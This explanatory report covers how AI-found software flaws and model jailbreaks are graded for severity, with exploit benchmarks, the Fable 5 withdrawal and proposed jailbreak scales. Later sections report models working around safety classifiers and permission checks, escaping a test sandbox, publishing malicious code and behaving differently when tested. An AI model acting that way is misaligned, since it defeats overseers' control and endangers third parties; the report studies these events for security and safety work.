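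In one case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a test build of V8. In the build that users get, the same input produced a harmless error message, so a sceptic could reasonably have called the flaw theoretical. With the defences off, GPT-5.4 turned the flaw into an exploit that ran code of its choosing. It could not do so with the defences on.

Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview six hours per flaw instead of two. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 exploits within half an hour and added almost none after that, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones at the end. Someone with a slow computer can find an MD5 collision by waiting longer, but no practical amount of extra time seems to let Opus 4.6 match what Mythos Preview does in an hour.

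The models also broke in through flaws other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret on 210 tasks but used the assigned flaw on only 120 of them, while Mythos Preview retrieved it on 226 and used the assigned flaw on 157. Usually the model had found a more useful flaw nearby, but sometimes it rejected the assigned flaw as unusable and searched for another. The two models broke in on nearly the same number of tasks, but Mythos Preview was well ahead at exploiting the assigned flaw, which is what a severity score grades.

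### One set of Firefox flaws, two Claude models

Anthropic has compared its models' ability to exploit flaws in Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported in March that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The model was much worse at exploiting what it found, and Anthropic counted two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits, and published the result on 7 April, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*.

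*claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a personal blog post, describes the formal version of the test. It used 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with five attempts at each. The target imitated the part of the browser that handles web pages, but without the sandbox that normally confines it. An attempt succeeded if the model could run any code it chose. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%), compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

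The attacker looks ninety times stronger by this measure, which counts attempts rather than flaws. Almost every successful run ended up using the same two flaws, whichever crash it had started from. *Firefox 147*, an extract from Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, shows that without those two flaws the model's rate of full success falls to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6's to about zero. Mythos Preview used four different flaws to gain full control, and Opus 4.6 used one. For a team deciding what to patch, that increase is more useful than the ninetyfold figure. The change of model made two flaws in the set easy to exploit and left most of the others about as hard as before.

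In another test on already patched flaws, Anthropic counted an exploit only if it worked on the faulty version of the program and failed on the repaired one, which rules out success through some other flaw. Mythos Preview wrote eight different exploits in about twelve hours, the first in just under an hour, and Opus 4.8 wrote two. This comparison is less controlled than the Firefox one because, according to Anthropic, the earlier crash-finding stage did not compare the models directly on the same bugs.

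These are a company's reports on its own products, and frightening results also help promote a model as powerful. Wang and colleagues' test, which university researchers designed, found a similar gap between the same two models. But Anthropic ran both models for the researchers, so the test isn't a fully independent check.

### What a defence is worth against a stronger attacker

The exploit counts in the ExploitGym table are relevant to how CVSS treats difficulty. Turning on the standard defences cut GPT-5.4's successes from 54 to 3, a factor of 18. It cut GPT-5.5's by a factor of about 6 and Mythos Preview's by 3.5. The same defences were much less effective against the stronger models. The factor of 18 is imprecise because it rests on only three remaining successes, but the trend is probably real, since the four weaker models had no exploits that worked with the defences on.

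*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported in February 2026 that every agent it tested failed against up-to-date, production-grade defences, and called this a clear capability ceiling. It tested attacks on networks, so the ExploitGym results don't contradict it directly. But three months later, models were getting past some widely used defences, and anyone who had graded flaws assuming those defences would hold would have had to regrade them.

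The Attack Complexity metric in CVSS version 4.0 records whether an attacker must get past defences of this kind. No published study seems to break down AI models' success by that metric or by CVSS score. CVE-Bench can't be used for such a study because all its flaws score 9.0 or more. Ullah and colleagues split their results by type of weakness, kind of software and whether demonstration code existed. The closest ExploitGym comes to such a breakdown is a remark that models did better on V8 flaws reported by people than on those found by an automated tool, and that flaws reported by people tend to have higher severity ratings.

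Such a study would give successive models the same set of flaws, which differ only in Attack Complexity. In a hypothetical result, an older model exploits 20 of 100 flaws rated Low and 2 of 100 rated High, and its successor exploits 60 and 40. Low-complexity flaws would then be one and a half times as likely to be exploited as high-complexity ones, down from ten times. If the flaws were remotely exploitable and gave complete control, their CVSS 3.1 scores would still be 9.8 and 8.1, and a team that patched all the 9.8s first would be relying on a difference in exploitability that had mostly disappeared.

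If the successor exploited 60 and 6, the ten-to-one ratio would have held, and a constant Base score would still rank the flaws correctly even though all of them had become more dangerous. A third possible result is that models exploit the two groups equally often from the start, in which case the metric is no use to a defender against these attackers. This is plausible, since difficulty ratings did little to separate attacked flaws from the rest in Allodi and Massacci's data.

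FIRST could reply that Attack Complexity records whether a defence stands in the way of exploiting a flaw, which doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. That would justify the rating, but not the number of points it takes off the score, because experts chose that number with human attackers in mind.

A fall in the cost of finding flaws would not change a Base score either, because CVSS assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tracks the cost of finding one critical V8 flaw that was absent from the models' training data. No model on sale could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July and one for $4 in September. Xint sells tools for finding vulnerabilities and tested only this flaw, so the fall in cost may not be typical.

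### How far the results carry outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these tests use flaws that were already public, so a model's training data may have included them. BB Arena avoids this by using 100 private practice targets, and it gives the agent no source code or hints. On its November 2026 leaderboard the best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22 targets, far below the 90% OpenAI reported on CVE-Bench. Memorization may explain some of the difference, but BB Arena also has a much stricter test of success, which requires the agent to prove all four steps. As with the two Opus models, the newer release wasn't always better. xAI's Grok 4.6 solved 21 targets and Grok 4.7 solved 18.

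The use of public flaws is less of a weakness than it may seem, because attackers use them too. Users are exposed from the day a fix becomes visible until they install it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) took security fixes that were visible in Firefox's published code but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

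Filters do matter for models that companies keep on their own servers. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any ExploitGym task. The table therefore shows what someone could do with approved access or after getting past those filters, not what an ordinary customer could do in May 2026.

Other choices in the tests lowered the results. A determined attacker could make more than one attempt and spend more than two hours, and the agents had no specialised tools. Giving them the source code raised the results. *CyberBinGym* (2026) withheld it and supplied only the compiled programs, which are usually all that an attacker on commercial software has. The agents could recover the flaw in most tasks, but OpenAI's Codex exploited only 20%, Anthropic's Claude 6% and Moonshot AI's Kimi none.

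A fixed set of flaws also stops being useful once an attacker can exploit nearly all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks instead of single flaws. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest network the institute had built.

AI models' success at writing exploits in tests has not yet produced a matching rise in attacks. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws grew only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the best models went from a handful of exploits to more than a hundred on one test. The gap is probably due partly to delay and partly to the strongest models being behind filters or restricted access. Attackers also may not have been short of exploits, since they already had far more usable flaws than they used, and writing an exploit is only one part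 of an attack. If so, cheaper exploits would change which flaws attackers choose before they change the number of attacks. EPSS scores would be slow to reflect that shift, because they depend partly on whether exploit code is public, and an attacker who can get a private exploit written for a few hundred dollars doesn't need to wait for a public one.

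## Severity scales proposed for AI flaws

Jailbreaking a model that can write exploits may give someone anywhere from almost none to nearly all of that ability. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much one jailbreak unlocked. They had no agreed scale for measuring this, and the dispute took a public model offline for almost three weeks.

### How Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn

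Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.2 pair, on 9 June. As with the later pair, only Fable, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials two days later about research in which its staff had bypassed those safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Amazon's complaint was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic.

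On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave it 90 minutes to comply without detailing the threat. That evening, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

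The Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called this a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said the flaws were minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models without any jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit reproduced it, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

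Those tests were the company's own, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked the model for help that ordinary defenders need. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

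In the same report, an administration official said that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the danger was the model behind the safeguards, and any method of getting past them was a sign that a worse method might follow. Anthropic, by contrast, graded only what the researchers had got out of the model. Software scorers disagree in the same way when one rates what a finder demonstrated and another rates what an attacker could go on to do.

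The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Rating a jailbreak too high therefore mainly burdens people who never intended an attack.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Developers can't eliminate jailbreaks, so they will keep receiving reports of them and need a way to identify the urgent ones. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic also thinks perfect resistance is probably impossible.

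Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the start of July. It had worked on the draft with partners in Project Glasswing, Amazon among them. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the scorer judges | Lowest ratings | Highest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
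| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

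Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert in hacking or only a beginner, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled someone must be with language models to get that output. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because picking the few good answers out of many bad ones takes the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

The scorer adds the four ratings, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however public or easy it is. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Its examples, summarised in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), include a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4) and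 a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials (CJS-0).

Adding the scores lets high ratings on some axes make up for a low rating on another. Suppose each axis is scored out of 4. One jailbreak gets a model to coach beginners in attacks that experts already know, so it scores 1 for capability gain, but it works on everything, needs a single prompt and is public. Its total is 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. Another produces an expert-level attack on one important program, takes moderate effort and is known only to its finder. Its total is 4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6, although a government might well worry about it more.

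Under Anthropic's CJS, the calculated severity level is a minimum, which the scorer may raise but never lower. The listed reasons for raising it are that the jailbreak yields a novel, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable; that no fix will be ready soon; and that the jailbreak combines with other open findings into something materially worse. CVSS gives a chain of flaws its own score and leaves the individual scores unchanged, so CJS gives the scorer more freedom when flaws combine.

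The floor doesn't restrict the ratings used to calculate the total. A scorer who wants a low level can get one by rating capability gain 0, whatever the other ratings are. In the example of the public jailbreak for beginners, changing that one rating from 1 to 0 drops the level from the top of the scale to the bottom. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about capability gain. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would have been CJS-0, and an official who feared the model behind the safeguard would have rejected that rating for the same reason as before.

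CJS adds up ordered categories, as CVSS did before version 4.0, so the objection that Spring and colleagues raised against CVSS applies to it too. Its definitions don't establish that one step up in breadth adds as much severity as one step up in discoverability. Adding the categories also doesn't make each level several times worse than the last, unless somebody has measured the harm. However, five levels imply less precision than a score like 7.3, and the scale is a draft on which Anthropic has asked for criticism.

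### Measuring against what attackers can already do

The attacker baseline is what attackers can already do without the flaw being graded. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, which let strangers take over servers and became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken present-day model finds it, the gain is zero because every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even though the model does the same thing.

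Fable's safeguards use the same baseline as the scale. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as high-risk, and aims to block it, when other widely available models couldn't easily find them. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find as low-risk, and expects to allow much of it. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model.

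CVSS also counts only what a flaw adds, but its comparison is much narrower. It gives a flaw in one web server the same score whether or not attackers have a similar flaw in another company's web server. The difference makes sense because breaking into one bank is no substitute for breaking into another, whereas a working exploit is equally useful whichever model wrote it.

That defence depends on the attacker having access to the other source. A rival model belongs in the baseline if anyone can use it for the task without a jailbreak, but much less clearly if it needs one. Anthropic's June statement accounted for this by claiming that other models could find the flaws without a bypass. GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that wrote Firefox exploits in Lee's experiment, is a still firmer baseline because attackers can run it without any filters.

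If jailbroken rivals did count, five companies whose models all have a jailbreak that produces the same dangerous output could each grade their own jailbreak 0, because each would find no capability gain over the other four models. Each would be right that fixing its model alone wouldn't stop attackers from getting the output, but fixing all five would. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, uses a measure that avoids this problem. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That cost doesn't fall to zero because another model is equally cheap to break, and costs can be compared as ratios, unlike CJS sums. However, the cost measures the strength of the safeguard and not the harm that follows a jailbreak.

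Log4Shell is also a favorable example for the scale because the scanners that raised the baseline help defenders at least as much as attackers. The baseline can rise without that benefit. If a freely available model can exploit Firefox flaws that users haven't patched yet, a jailbreak giving the same ability adds little and would get a low CJS level, even though users are in more danger than before. A low level means that fixing the jailbreak would achieve little, but it is not evidence that the behaviour is safe.

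### Two other scales for jailbreaks that leak dangerous capability

While Fable was still offline, CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposed a scale for the US government to use. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Its analyst Ben Hayum wanted two agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. They would then judge each one on four axes:

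- universality: whether it works for one prompt, for many in one field or across several fields
- depth: whether it lasts for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task carried out by an agent
- unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is, and whether people could get it elsewhere
- diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

Three of these correspond roughly to axes in CJS, but depth does not. Depth matters for hacking because hacking usually takes many steps. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, but days to extend it to the long tasks that agents perform. CJS might partly capture depth under breadth, since Anthropic notes that a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

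Hayum gives no formula for combining the axes, but wants the government's response to grow stronger as the risk rises. The options range from patching the jailbreak, through restricting the model to users who have proved their identity, to cutting off public access. The government could also strengthen the systems that attackers would probably target, which a developer grading its own model can't do. In the June outline that preceded its draft scale, Anthropic attached a response only to the most severe class, promising to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. Its example was a jailbreak already being used to devastate power grids or banking systems, so the damage would have begun before the response. The draft scale is better here because a jailbreak can reach CJS-4 before anyone has used it in an attack.

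The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a framework in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026, Tom's Hardware) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match the first three CJS axes, so the industry seems to be settling on the same basic questions. The bigger change is that the scale comes from a body to which both Anthropic and OpenAI belong, which gives it a better chance of meaning the same thing at each company. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named in June.

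### 0DIN's score for prohibited output

0DIN, a generative AI bug bounty programme started by Mozilla, had an earlier scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* compares JEF to CVSS and bases it on three inputs: "blast radius", or how many models, and how many companies' models, a jailbreak works on; retargetability, or how easily people can turn the same technique to other subjects; and output fidelity, or how much of the prohibited content the model produces. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, describes separate modules that score fidelity from 0 to 100 for subjects such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. These scores feed into an overall JEF score from 0 to 10.

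The formula can rank a less useful jailbreak above a more useful one, because none of its three inputs compares the output with what attackers could find elsewhere. In an invented example, one jailbreak works on ten models from five companies and on three subjects, with an average fidelity of 90. A second works on one model and one subject, with a fidelity of 60. The first is higher on every input, so it ranks higher whatever weight the formula gives each one. But the ten models are small and old, and can only repeat what is in a chemistry textbook, while the single model is the strongest available and gave a partial answer to a question no textbook covers. An attacker would want the second jailbreak, and by the logic of CJS's first axis the first would score 0.

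JEF's compensating strength is consistency. Two testers who count the models on which a jailbreak works should get the same number, and a program can check an output against a list of expected content. Judging whether advice would speed up an expert attacker is much harder to do consistently, and the experiments with CVSS raters suggest that people would disagree about it a good deal. JEF suits a bounty programme that has to pay many finders by a rule they can check, but it is less suitable for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

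### Scores for flaws in agents and AI products

Jailbreak scales assume that the user is the attacker. When an agent works for an innocent user, the harm usually comes from an outsider who manipulates the agent or from the agent's own mistakes. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, the web security foundation, addresses these cases. Version 0.8 lists ten core risks in descending order of expert-rated severity. The first is an agent misusing its tools, and the second is an agent breaking its access limits. The list also includes failures that spread from one agent to others, and agents whose actions nobody can trace.

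Some of the scenarios need no attacker. In one, a trading agent misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to shut down, so staff have to disconnect it from the network. In another, an agent with high privileges mistakes a request to clear a cache for an instruction to delete the whole file system. OWASP notes that an attacker could also cause this, but the agent's ordinary permissions are enough. The agent that borrowed someone else's access token in Anthropic's test would belong under the second core risk.

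AIVSS supplements CVSS. The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 score, then rates ten factors that make an agent more dangerous than ordinary software with the same flaw. OWASP calls this amplification and describes the agent's autonomy as a "force multiplier". The ratings are combined with a multiplier for the current threat to give an Agentic AI Risk Score. The main equation combines that score with the CVSS score and a factor for existing defences, and the result falls into a severity band. The approach makes sense for a flaw in a tool that an agent uses, because the flaw has an ordinary CVSS score and an agent that calls the tool a thousand times a day without supervision makes the flaw more dangerous.

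AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, which is its weak point when there is no attacker. CVSS assumes a human attacker, so the scorer has to imagine an attack. When language models applied CVSS to similar jailbreaks, their integrity ratings ranged from none to high. Any such disagreement enters the AIVSS score before its ten factors are applied. Unlike early versions of CVSS, the AIVSS documentation includes a caveat about the difference between ordered ratings and true measurements.

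OWASP also assigns AIVSS scores to the ten core risks. These scores illustrate the method, but "agentic AI tool misuse" covers everything from a wasted query to a wiped disk, so a single score for it can't help anyone decide what to fix. The entries for some risks also list "future unknowns", attack techniques that may become significant as agents improve.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI vulnerabilities groups flaws by kind instead of using a formula. The kinds are manipulating a model's responses, tampering with the model or its training data, and extracting information it should not reveal. It then assigns each flaw a band such as critical, important or low, depending partly on how the product uses the model, including whether other users see its output or are affected by it. The classification is meant to protect Microsoft's customers, and someone who gets a chatbot to produce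 prohibited content in a private session has not attacked any of them.

| Scale | Inputs | How they combine | Main harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVSS 0.8 (OWASP) | CVSS 4.0 score, ten factors about the agent, current threat, defences | Equation that amplifies the CVSS score | Agents that misuse tools or access |
| JEF (0DIN) | Models and companies affected, range of subjects, prohibited content produced | Formula giving 0 to 10 | Prohibited output |
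| Microsoft's classification | Kind of flaw, how the product uses the model | Bands, with no formula | Harm to users of Microsoft's products |
| CJS (Anthropic) | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Sum giving levels 0 to 4, which scorers may only raise | Help with cyberattacks |
| CNAS proposal | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Officials' judgement | Dangerous capabilities reaching many people |

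### Context that the jailbreak scales leave out

Resilient Cyber criticises Anthropic's criteria for ignoring where the model is deployed. The same technique could work on a customer service chatbot and on an agent with unsupervised access to a company's production systems, but it would be far more serious on the agent. Resilient Cyber argues that the scale should account for the systems the model can reach, the data it can read and what it can do on its own. It also predicts, from experience with CVSS, that most organisations will never make such adjustments themselves.

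The criticism is strong for agents but weak for the misuse that CJS was meant to grade. When a criminal jailbreaks Fable to get help with an attack, the target is somebody else's network, and the only deployment involved is the criminal's own subscription, which is much the same for every criminal. When an outsider hijacks a company's agent, the company is the victim, and the severity depends almost entirely on the agent's permissions. One number can't describe both situations well. The article's author, a founding member of AIVSS, would like that project to host a common standard. AIVSS does start from the agent's situation, but none of its main steps resembles capability gain, so it would need a new part to address the June dispute.

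### Developers grading their own models

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, object that developers decide the severity of jailbreaks of their own products, often by rules they don't publish. A finding that one company puts in its top class might barely interest another. Developers also like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down successful jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper reports sending xAI evidence in October 2025 that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and getting only an automated reply. Both writers have an interest in the matter, since Barton-Cooper submits jailbreaks and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. But their complaint is specific and fits the experience in software, where makers also tend to score their own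 flaws lower than others do.

Software had a second scorer, so the public record for one Windows flaw showed both Microsoft's rating of 7.5 and NIST's 9.1. By contrast, the outside opinions on Fable's jailbreak in June did not include scores. Moussouris gave hers to a reporter after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. Anthropic said the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter.

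Secrecy can also lower the CJS level itself. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential rates 0 for discoverability, and developers can make confidentiality a condition of reporting. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks requires a non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed problems. If the company extended CJS to those subjects, signing the agreement would lower the severity rating of the signer's finding. The rating would be accurate in one sense, since fewer attackers would know the technique. But someone else may find it independently, as happened with Heartbleed within two weeks. CVSS avoids relying on secrecy by assuming that the attacker already knows about the flaw.

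Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that Anthropic has become much more open about cyber jailbreaks. Its new programme on HackerOne, a bug-reporting platform, accepts reports on Fable 5 from anyone and requires no non-disclosure agreement. Finders may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want other developers to join. They also propose that an independent expert hear appeals against a developer's grade. A company could override the expert only with its leadership's approval, and overrides would be included in published statistics, which would reveal a habit of grading too low.

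One longer-term proposal is an outside clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and publish figures on how long fixes take. Resilient Cyber suggests that an existing body such as OWASP could own the scale. Neither arrangement would be wholly independent of AI developers. AIVSS's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and the clearinghouse would pay its bounties with developers' money. Some developer involvement is hard to avoid because developers have the logs and the strongest models. Similarly, many of the FIRST volunteers who work on CVSS are employed by companies whose products they might have to score. As a safeguard, anyone can recalculate a CVSS score from its published vector. AI developers could allow the same check by publishing the four ratings behind each CJS level.

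### Whether an AI flaw can have a CVE

The CVE programme accepts flaws in AI products. In 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak a company's internal data to an outsider, and rated it 9.3. Flaws in software for building AI applications, such as Langflow, get CVE identifiers like those in any other program.

A jailbreak of the model itself is harder to classify. The programme's definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a breach of a security policy. A developer's list of forbidden uses might count as such a policy, but the usual victim of a jailbreak is a third party who has never used the product. Whoever assigns identifiers for the product decides first whether a flaw gets one, and developers have mostly kept jailbreaks out of the reporting channels that lead to that decision.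 A version of Anthropic's ordinary bug bounty policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks finders to send an email instead. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also exclude them from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

Since July 2026, people who find AI flaws have also been able to report them to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, a free tool released by researchers from several American universities. CERT/CC has coordinated fixes between software makers since 1988, so it has experience with flaws that affect several companies at once, as some jailbreaks do, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

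Many of a CVE's uses would not apply to jailbreaks of models that run on a company's own servers. Users have no patch to install, and the developer can change its classifiers overnight without publishing a version number. A CVE identifier would still let people check that they are discussing the same flaw. In June, Anthropic had to work from a report it believed was the basis for the government's order.

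## Grading an AI flaw whose harm depends on future capability

An identifier helps only while people can tell that they are discussing the same flaw. This was easy with OpenSSL because the faulty lines stayed in the code until someone replaced them. CVSS relies on that permanence. It also assumes, with little discussion, that the attacker is someone other than the flawed program, that anyone with the right version can reproduce the flaw, that a patch removes it, and that attacks leave enough traces for somebody to eventually find out. These assumptions usually hold for software. All of them are less secure for language models, but they weaken in different ways for a safeguard that people can bypass than for a tendency that the model acts on by itself.

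### The flaw changes with the model

When a developer puts a more capable model behind an old safeguard, an old jailbreak gives attackers more help. Rowhammer, the nearest hardware parallel, also became more dangerous over time, but that was predictable because manufacturers kept shrinking memory cells.

A tendency is a pattern in what a model does, not a faulty line of code, and each round of training can strengthen or weaken it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates that model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5. So newer models don't reliably behave better than older ones. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

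A grade for either kind of flaw therefore has to name a model version. FIRST already allows one flaw to have different Base scores on different platforms, and model versions could be treated the same way. The drawback is that someone has to retest every release, whereas Heartbleed didn't need a new score each time attackers got faster computers.

### The model as its own attacker

A jailbreak resembles a software exploit fairly closely, since a person is trying to get past a safeguard, but a model's own harmful tendency does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* distinguishes what a malicious person could ask a model to do from how a capable model behaves when somebody sets it a hard task, lets it act partly on its own and doesn't fully enforce the limits on it. It also warns that both could happen together.

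The difference matters because the CVSS Base score leaves out the attacker's motive. That is reasonable for a flaw that strangers can reach over the internet, since among several billion people somebody will want to exploit it. But if the only possible attacker is the agent, the grade should depend mostly on whether the agent would try. FIRST leaves likelihood out of the Base score because it depends on things outside the flaw, like the attic in Robinson's rug example. An agent's readiness to take a password is part of the agent, so that reason doesn't apply.

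An AI agent's rare bad habit will show up in proportion to how much people use the agent, whereas a software flaw that no attacker exploits causes no harm, however many machines have it. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and according to Anthropic the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. At that upper limit, a million outputs would contain 100 such cases.

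### Reproducing the flaw and patching it

OpenSSL had a flaw that returned its memory to anyone who sent a request with a false length, so testers could reproduce it reliably. A language model's output is partly random, so reproducing a flaw in one means measuring how often it occurs. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, a tester who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Many jailbreaks also work only after several tries, but an attacker has a reason to keep trying.

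The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic measured this awareness in its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the model's awareness of being tested from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the judge could connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour.

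A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use, or worse. The agent that published a malicious package in July's incidents behaved worse because it had convinced itself that everything it touched was a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the flaw is still there and marking it as fixed would be a mistake.

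An AI flaw can be easier to patch than a software flaw, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everybody at once. Nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, however. It is also harder to know whether a patch to a model has worked. The glibc bug was a 3 in the code that should have been a 4, whereas the evidence that a tendency has been fixed is a lower rate on a test, and the developer may not know what lowered it. Even if a model shows no failures in 1,700 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is nearly 0.2%.

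### What the logs contain

Developers are better placed than the owners of servers hit by Heartbleed because they can keep transcripts of everything the models they run do. But the incidents of 2026 show that developers may keep transcripts without reading them.

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

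According to its account of the four cases, Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, although it depends on one Claude model judging the work of others. The January incident also came to light only after seven months and bad news from another company.

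Transcripts are less useful for jailbreaks. They contain what the model wrote, but not what the person did with it. If somebody uses the output to break into a bank, the bank's records probably won't show that a model helped.

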